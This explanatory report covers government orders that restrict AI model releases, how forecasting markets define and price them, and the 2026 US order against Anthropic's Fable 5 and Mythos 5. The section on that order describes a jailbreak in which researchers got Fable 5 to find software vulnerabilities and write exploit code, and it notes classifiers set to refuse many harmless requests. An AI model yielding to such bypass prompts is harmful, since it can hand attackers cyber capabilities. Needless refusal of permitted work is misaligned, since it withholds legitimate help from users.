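# Government orders that delay or restrict the release of AI models: what counts, who can issue them, and forecasts of when they come

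## How is an AI model released, and where can a government step in?

A binding restriction on the release of an AI model is an act of a public authority that legally requires a developer to withhold, delay, narrow or withdraw access to the model. Governments can impose one for safety or security reasons, for instance when officials fear that a model will help users break into computer networks. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two of them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Forecasters now try to estimate whether and when another such order will come. Both the law and the forecasts depend on how a model reaches its users, because what a government can still achieve varies with the form of release.

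### What a frontier model is

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights, which set the strengths of the connections in a neural network. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. They also distinguish a model from the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include filters that block harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without those filters.

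"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. In the United States, California defines the term more precisely by computing power, and the federal government does so by capability. California's SB 53, a state law on catastrophic risks from AI, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, according to the statutory text on CounselStack, a legal database. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also has a category of "large frontier developers" for companies with annual revenues above $500 million. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on a classified benchmark of its cyber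 skills.

California's threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but that number is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The federal threshold is based on the feared capability itself, though outsiders cannot check where it is set.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Companies have since adopted slightly different terms.

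A company's own staff use a model before anyone outside sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this internal deployment, assumes that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. The company can end internal use at any time. Regulators have less control over it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that current rules blur the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so they may not cover a model in daily use inside a company.

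In a partner-only release, the developer gives access to a named or vetted group of organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because the model was so good at finding exploitable flaws in software. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), a lawyer's account of those months, reports 20 partners at first and 150 later. Withdrawing the model is also simple in this case if the developer hasn't shared the weights, because it knows every user by name.

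Most customers reach a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and get answers back. The weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it preserves the developer's ability to enforce its usage policies, monitor use, and revoke access.

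A developer can open an API to ten firms or to anyone with a credit card, so offering a model through an API does not by itself determine how many people can use it. A model reaches general availability when any ordinary customer can use it. A staged release moves towards that point by giving access to successively larger groups. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a developer that starts with a few selected deployers has more time to find faults and, if it finds one, can update or shut down every hosted copy with little disruption.

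A model can still be shut down after it becomes generally available, but this is far more disruptive. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been open to general customers for three days.

Even after a hosted model is switched off, users keep the code it wrote and the software flaws it found. They may also have copied part of its ability by distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

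Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy, alter and run them on their own machines, and there is no switch to turn those copies off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and adds that users can remove the safeguards with relative ease. The copies are also hard to trace, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses in its advice on monitoring. A government could still order the developer to take down its own copy and publish no successor, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded. Some developers therefore offer a model through an API first and publish the weights only once they are confident that the risk is small.

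### Where a government can act

A government can step in before a model is released, or even before it is trained. It could require a licence or a test, and forbid the launch of a model that fails. The United States has no general requirement like this. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, that section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The release to partners may itself come weeks or months before general availability.

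The administration completed the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning one that is voluntary on paper but that developers cannot refuse in practice. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting regulators block internal training and internal use as well as commercial releases.

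During a staged release, officials can influence who gets access next and how quickly. This is less drastic than a ban, and it suits a government that wants defenders, such as banks and software firms, to have a powerful cyber tool before attackers do. Executive Order 14409 provides for this kind of cooperation in choosing early partners.

Once a model is released, a government can only order its withdrawal. The June 2026 order did this, and it could work because Anthropic held the weights. Forrest warns that acting after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models. An order can keep downloadable weights from spreading only if it comes before they are published.

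A government can also restrict a model only for some users, based on their nationality, location or customer type. The June order covered only foreign nationals but led to a total shutdown, which Forrest attributes to the difficulty of telling who is a foreign national. A partial restriction can therefore cut off every user when the developer has no quick way to sort them. It can also be a step towards restoring access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department later authorised release to specific trusted partners.

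Restriction by place has a longer history. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Of the 68 delays and non-releases, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 mainly to regulation, with data protection law as the chief obstacle. They had to infer the companies' reasons from public sources, so the split is a best guess. The study does at least show that a general rule can keep a model out of a region without any authority issuing an order about that model.

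### Orders, requests and company decisions

A model may be unavailable to customers because of a government order, a government request or the developer's own decision, and the difference matters legally and for counting such events. An order creates a legal duty, as the Commerce Department's did in June. A request creates no legal duty, and a limit that a company adopts in response to one is a requested restriction. Two weeks after the June order, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. A company-chosen restriction is one that the developer decides on by itself, such as the withholding of Mythos Preview in April. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes another, which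 Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up.

### How people forecast such events

Forecasts of government action on AI come mostly from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, users enter a probability for a question and revise it as news comes in, and the site publishes a combined probability. Users compete for a good record and don't stake money. On a prediction market, users trade contracts whose value depends on the outcome. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

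Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents and pays $1 if a US agency orders a developer to withdraw a model before the end of next year, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% buys, because they expect to gain 0.30 × $1 − $0.20 = $0.10 per contract. One who thinks it is 10% sells. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%.

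A contract's price only approximates the probability of an event, and the approximation is worst near 0 and 100%. Money tied up in a contract could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today. A contract on an event with practically no chance can stay at 2 cents, because a trader who bets against it must stake 98 cents for a year to win 2, a return of about 2%. Some exchanges pay interest on open positions, which weakens this effect. Fees also distort prices, and in a market with few traders, one stubborn person can shift the price by many points. Play-money markets avoid some of these problems, but their traders have much less incentive to correct a wrong price.

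After the outcome is known, one can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. It takes a long run of questions to tell skill from luck, because events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten.

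Every question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it as yes or no. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually settles it. Metaculus and Kalshi settle questions themselves, and Polymarket sends disputes to an outside vote. The criteria matter more than the title because the listed probability is the probability that the criteria will be met. A question titled "Will the US ban an AI model?" may require a formal order or accept a request that a company obeyed, and it may count any model or only those above a compute threshold. Two questions with nearly the same title can have very different probabilities just because their criteria differ.

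### Why "first" became a matter of definition

Before June 2026, a forecaster could ask when a government would first restrict a frontier model on security grounds without defining exactly what counted as a restriction, because no US order had been a borderline case. The order to Anthropic that month made the definition matter. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called the order unprecedented. A week later, *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) said more specifically that the order was new in applying export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology, to the mere use of a model.

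Whether the June order was also the first binding restriction of its kind anywhere depends on the definition. If data protection measures count, there were earlier cases in Europe. If the restriction must apply to all users, the order may not count, because it named only foreign nationals and left the wider shutdown to Anthropic. If the restriction must come before release, the order does not count, because Fable 5 was already on sale.

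## What counts as a binding restriction on safety grounds?

The June order to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI two weeks later each kept a new model from most customers. Only Anthropic faced penalties if it refused, although Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), reporting on the request, called the order "a similar directive".

A test with five conditions separates the two cases. A government act is a binding restriction on safety grounds if:

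- a public authority issues it;
- the developer has a legal duty to obey it, with a sanction behind that duty;
- fewer people can use the model than before, or than the developer had planned;
- the stated ground is safety or security;
- it targets a model or a class of models.

### The authority and the duty

A public authority can be a ministry, regulator, legislature or court. Under Manifold's forecasting question *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives*, rules, sanctions, executive orders, statutes and court-enforced orders all qualify. Pressure from another company does not qualify, even if it leads the government to act. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the June order to a report that Amazon's chief executive passed on to officials, in which an Amazon researcher described a jailbreak (a way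 around a model's safeguards). If Amazon had complained only to Anthropic, and Anthropic had then pulled the model, the government would not have restricted anything.

The June order clearly created a legal duty. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A threatened penalty is useful evidence of a legal duty because officials often phrase requests firmly. A letter that uses the word "must" but cites no law and threatens no penalty is probably still a request.

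A developer can have a duty to obey an order that later turns out to be unlawful. Reddie doubts that existing law settles whether a company "exports" a model when it keeps the weights in the United States and lets foreigners use it over the internet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that a US legal technology firm with Canadian developers sued the government over the order within two weeks. Even if a judge sided with the firm, Anthropic would still have had to act on 12 June under threat of penalties. The Manifold question on export controls likewise counts an order once the government has issued it and it is in force, even if the government later rescinds it or a court overturns it. Waiting for the courts to rule could leave the count open for years.

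Secrecy is a bigger practical problem, because a letter to one company doesn't have to appear in any public register. In this case Anthropic announced the order, and Bloomberg Government reported that a US official had confirmed the letter. If a letter stopped an unreleased model and both sides kept quiet, outsiders would see only that the model hadn't launched, so any count of binding restrictions is a minimum.

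### Fewer users than before, or than planned

Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* compares the number of people who can use a model with its "prior or planned availability". Including planned availability covers orders that stop a model before launch, when nobody has access to lose. But plans are harder to check than existing access. A public launch date is good evidence of a plan, while a company's later claim that it was about to launch is much weaker evidence.

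The comparison also keeps one episode from being counted twice. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that this second letter let the company offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions without a licence, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Although the letter created a government list of permitted users, it loosened the first order rather than adding a second, because more organisations could use Mythos 5 than on the day before. The same list would be a new restriction if an authority imposed it on a model that was about to become generally available.

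The test sets no minimum duration, so a ban of one day counts. An order to strengthen a model's filters doesn't count if the same people can still use the model, even if they find it less useful.

### The stated ground and the target

The wording of a restriction, or the law it cites, determines its ground. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction, but according to The Straits Times, the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Those citations are enough to make security the stated ground, even though Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern.

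The test uses the government's stated reason for a restriction, because outsiders can check what officials said but not what they privately wanted. A political quarrel presented as a security matter therefore counts in the same way as a sincere concern. In this case, the government and Anthropic were already in a quarrel. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about AI in war, and that Anthropic had sued.

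An order can remove a model completely on grounds other than safety. Manifold's *Will a US entity force OpenAI to delete any mainline GPT models* is about whether a court or agency will make OpenAI destroy models that it built with improperly obtained data. The reason for such an order would be how the company got the data, rather than what the models can do.

The act may name a model, as the June order did, or describe a class, such as all models above a certain level of computing power. It must be about the model itself and not about something a developer needs, such as chips, electricity or money, so a town's refusal to permit a data centre does not count. A ban on one use of AI, such as companion chatbots for children, does not count either if the same model stays available for all other uses. Metaculus draws a similar line in a question on federal safety rules. According to the copy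 of its definition in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a rule counts only if it depends on a model's general capability level or its status as a general-purpose model, and not on a particular application, audience or type of content.

### How forecasting questions draw the line

The Manifold question on OpenAI and xAI comes closest to the five conditions. A restriction counts only if a government body "legally required" it on security or safety grounds. If a company holds back a model because a government testing institute found a problem, that doesn't count, even when the company gives the finding as its reason. The question also excludes ordinary geoblocking and new limits on countries that were already under broad US export controls.

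The criteria have two drafting flaws. The rule that restrictions lifted within 72 hours "still count" appears in the list of things that do *not* qualify. The list of things that do qualify includes any access tier with nationality checks, without repeating that a government must have ordered them. If OpenAI began asking for passports on its own initiative, traders could dispute whether that counts, although the opening sentence of the criteria suggests it would not.

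Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* uses a much looser definition. Its author says it won't be "particularly legalistic" and accepts any delay or withdrawal under pressure from the US government. The question was prompted by an Axios report that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause its release and turned to export controls when the request failed. The author would have counted a delay by Anthropic in response to that first request.

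That sequence is a good argument for including requests, because a developer that has watched a competitor refuse one and then receive an order has a strong reason to agree. But companies agree to requests for many reasons, including goodwill and wanting more time for testing, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason was decisive.

Both questions cover OpenAI and run to the end of 2026, but the staggered release of GPT-5.6 seems to qualify as a yes only under the looser rules.

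Polymarket's criteria, which Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026) reproduces, count any formal federal action that generally removes a major model from public access within the United States, "regardless of its stated purpose or nominal target". One example in the criteria is a ban on foreign users that leads the company to cut off access for everyone. An antitrust or copyright order with the same result would also count.

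In other respects this question is narrower than the five conditions. The model must already have been public, so an order that stops a launch does not count. Nor does an order issued in December that removes access only in January. A ban that in practice affects only foreigners also doesn't count, because Americans keep their access. The same letter from the Commerce Department could therefore lead the market to resolve as yes for a company that can't sort its customers by nationality, but as no for one that can. The looser Manifold question avoids this because, according to its author, cutting off only non-Americans would have been enough.

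For open models, Polymarket judges a ban by the government's intent rather than by its effect on access. The rules in Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026) require formal action "with the intent to ban" public access, and a ban counts once the government enacts it, even if it takes effect later. This suits downloadable weights, because a market that required access to end might never settle as yes.

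Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) is about whether the government holds a veto, not whether it uses one. The government could have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier models for years without blocking any. It could also block a model without that power by using an older law not written for AI, as happened in June. A department that can demand a licence by letter arguably already has a veto in substance, and the word "formal" doesn't settle whether that counts. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* likewise accepts a safety law under which a model "could in principle" be refused, even if none ever is.

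An automated trading account bought yes shares on the export control question, explaining in a comment that the criteria were "a wide net". It added that its estimate would be too high if routine updates to export lists did not count. Manifold's *Will any OpenAI models be restricted to US in 2026?* is also broad, because it accepts a limit "by law or policy". OpenAI's own policy could therefore resolve the question yes without any government involvement.

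### Hard cases

The table applies the five conditions to seven cases that forecasters and journalists might classify differently.

| Case | Condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A request that the developer obeys, as with GPT-5.6 | Legal duty | The developer may refuse without breaking a law |
| A ban on foreign users that leads the firm to shut off everyone, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | The order itself takes access away from foreign nationals |
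| A privacy ban on a chatbot | Safety or security ground | The ground is the handling of personal data |
| A general rule that developers must file their models with a regulator | Fewer users | The rule alone holds back no particular model, though a refusal under it can |
| Chip controls that slow a foreign developer | Legal duty; target | The duty falls on chip suppliers, and the rule is about chips |
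| A ban on government purchase | Legal duty | The duty falls on agencies, and the developer may sell to everyone else |
| A company's own geoblocking | Public authority; legal duty | The company decides |

OpenAI was openly reluctant about GPT-5.6, saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). But reluctance alone doesn't turn a request into an order, and Semafor called the reviews under that month's executive order "nominally voluntary". The case for treating a request as a duty would be much stronger if a developer could show that officials had threatened it with a specific penalty for refusing.

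The June order counts because of what it required, not because of the worldwide shutdown that followed. It would have met the same five conditions even if Anthropic had been able to exclude foreign nationals within the hour and keep serving Americans. The shutdown helps measure the harm, but it determines whether the order counts only under rules like Polymarket's.

A filing rule, which requires every developer to register a model and wait for an answer, does not by itself count as a binding restriction. It delays some releases, but developers know about the wait and plan for it, so no official has disrupted an existing plan. If the regulator refuses a particular model for safety reasons, or delays its application beyond the usual wait for those reasons, fewer people can use that model than its developer had planned, and the refusal or delay can meet all five conditions.

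Bans on government purchase can affect many people. Broadband Breakfast reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, which must have taken the model away from many civil servants at work. But Trump addressed the agencies, not Anthropic, and the public kept its access. A 2025 Polymarket question about a ban of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, excluded such cases by requiring, according to the copy on Struct, that the ban be "legally enforceable" and apply to the majority of Americans.

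Companies can also geoblock models in response to law, as with the models that GovAI found reached Europe late. A company that skips a region because it dislikes the general rules there is still making its own choice, as is a company that stops for safety reasons. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, it also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News reports that Amodei called this training delay a proactive step. The release pause meets the conditions on users, ground and target, but no authority ordered it.

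### The chip rule of November 2026

The newest chip controls may delay some models for months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, put a new rule into force on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Large" means more than 12 million units on a scale of chip performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the estimate in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese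 AI model development*.

Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The Business Times reports on two of these companies, citing people familiar with them. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and the rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

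One could reasonably count this as a restriction. A public authority issued the rule, and the press release, BIS (2026), presented it as a way to stop foreign actors from getting around existing controls and threatening national security. If the forecasts are right, fewer people will be able to use GLM-5.5 this winter than Z.AI had planned. For a customer waiting for the model, it makes little difference whether the government blocked the model or the chips.

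The rule nevertheless puts the duty on chip suppliers, so Z.AI could finish GLM-5.5 on other hardware and publish it without breaking the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also deleted the export control category for advanced model weights. That category came from a January 2025 regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce.

According to Holland & Knight, officials also want to require a licence for chips in a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A developer that serves Chinese customers from rented servers abroad could therefore find it harder to get computing power. This part of the rule comes closest to targeting models, but the licence is still for the chips.

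It is also hard to say how much of any delay the rule causes. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because the American companies had become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with Z.AI told the Business Times. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't have had its full effect in November. Anyone who counted the rule would also have to consider the earlier US chip controls, going back to October 2022, and estimate which models each one delayed.

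### A strict and a broad reading

On the strict reading, which applies unless otherwise noted, a binding restriction is an act that meets all five conditions. The June order meets them, as would an order that stops a model before launch, a ban on publishing certain weights, or an order that withdraws a model from users in one foreign country. An order counts from the day it binds the developer, and it counts once, however many models it covers.

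The broad reading keeps the conditions on the public authority, the number of users and the target, but relaxes the other two. A request is enough if the government or the developer confirms it and the developer limits the release in response. Any stated ground is enough, including privacy. The request to OpenAI and the privacy ban therefore count only under the broad reading. Chip controls, bans on government purchase, general filing rules and a company's own geoblocking don't count under either reading.

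The strict reading is easier to apply because one document can often decide the case, but it can miss a large change in how governments influence releases. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". If developers keep such promises and agree to each new request, officials could shape every major launch, and the number of binding restrictions under the strict reading would still be one.

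The broad reading includes this influence but depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, but another developer might say only that it needed more time for testing. The broad reading also counts a legally binding privacy order together with an informal phone call about cyber risks, so a broad count is informative only if it separates orders from requests.

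## What did the US order of June 2026 do?

The 12 June order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Anthropic and the reporters who saw the government's letters agree on nearly every date. Anthropic and the government still disagree about how dangerous Fable 5 was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

### From release to warning

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026)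 confirms the date and reports that Claude would pass cybersecurity questions to a different model, Opus 4.8. The underlying model still had its hacking skills, so the public launch depended on the safeguards.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified officials of the upcoming launch several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

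The administration and Anthropic had already clashed over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls, while a source close to Anthropic says it cut the telecommunications company off without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, the idea of using export law against Anthropic predated the jailbreak that triggered the order.

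Soon after the launch, SecurityWeek reported that a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks had publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Officials acted on a separate warning from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had also bypassed the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had raised the matter almost by accident, on a call with the White House about something else, but Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person who says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios.

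### Friday 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Cai and Haslett report that the officials then tried to reach Amodei. A person close to Anthropic says officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Amodei spoke with about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

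NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official who called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Cai and Haslett describe a 24-hour effort to persuade the company. They probably count from Amazon's warning on Thursday, since in their account officials went looking for Amodei only after Friday's meeting. By Anthropic's timeline, the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, a little over four hours after the 1 pm call.

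Some later accounts attach the 90-minute deadline to the order. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), for example, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. In the Axios account, however, that deadline came with the earlier demand, which had no legal force. The order took effect immediately, though Anthropic needed several hours to carry it out. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that kept calling Fable 5 to see when it would stop working, and he lost access at 9:59 pm.

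### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by The Straits Times. It was an is-informed letter, a non-public notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic could in principle have obtained a licence, but until it did, it could not lawfully give foreign nationals access to the models.

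The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States because it included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals on American soil that the law treats as exports. It therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work. Read literally, "any destination worldwide" would also have cut off an American customer in London, and Herrera and Nolan describe the order as covering any user abroad.

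The order did not require Anthropic to disable the models for US citizens in the United States (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It later explained that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or a billing address can suggest where a customer is, but neither shows the customer's nationality. Anthropic had a few hours' notice, and with a few weeks it might have been able to build an identity check for American users.

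Bloomberg's reporters, whose story ran in The Straits Times, found no reason in the letter for the restrictions. But Reuters' reporters, who also saw a copy, wrote in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026) that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the letter named a risk without giving evidence for it.

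Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could only comply by shutting it down. The first claim is well supported, because the administration had asked earlier that day for the models to be withdrawn altogether. The second is plausible but unproven. Officials may have used the fastest legal tool they had without considering how a company would tell which users the controls covered.

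### The dispute over the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known. In a post on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how a flaw could be exploited.

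Anthropic mainly argued that other models could do the same. When it repeated the work, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's classifiers should have blocked the request, but only because it had set them to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon had got a response to one of these harmless requests but had not gained access to the model's dangerous abilities.

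These are the company's own tests, but some outside evidence is consistent with their results. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But she got the report from Anthropic, not from Amazon or the government. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

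David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's fullest public account in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks added that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

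Much of the disagreement arose because Anthropic judged what Amazon had extracted, which was modest on the available evidence, while officials worried about what else the safeguards were meant to block. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that a weaker model can find the same flaw, because jailbreaking that model would expose nothing more dangerous. Even a narrow hole in Fable 5's safeguards, however, suggests that a wider one may exist. But Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. If that is true, recalling models over any hole would prevent every developer from selling a model of this kind.

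Whether Anthropic "refused" depends on what officials had asked for. It did not take the model down when they asked, and Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the problem. The company later trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier was ready by the end of June, so Anthropic probably could not have properly fixed the problem within 90 minutes, and withdrawing the model was in practice the only way to meet the demand to fix or withdraw it.

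The White House may have had another motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, from a single unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The article doesn't identify the group or explain how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. But the suspicion fits the fear of foreign military use in Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak does.

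### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 18 June four members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether officials had first sought a voluntary pause and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. A day later, President Trump said that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

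The letter of 26 June allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 and also covered foreign employees. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. An approved bank, for example, could let its staff use the model without checking their nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

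Fable 5 stayed under the original order for another four days. In that time, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer one. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers.

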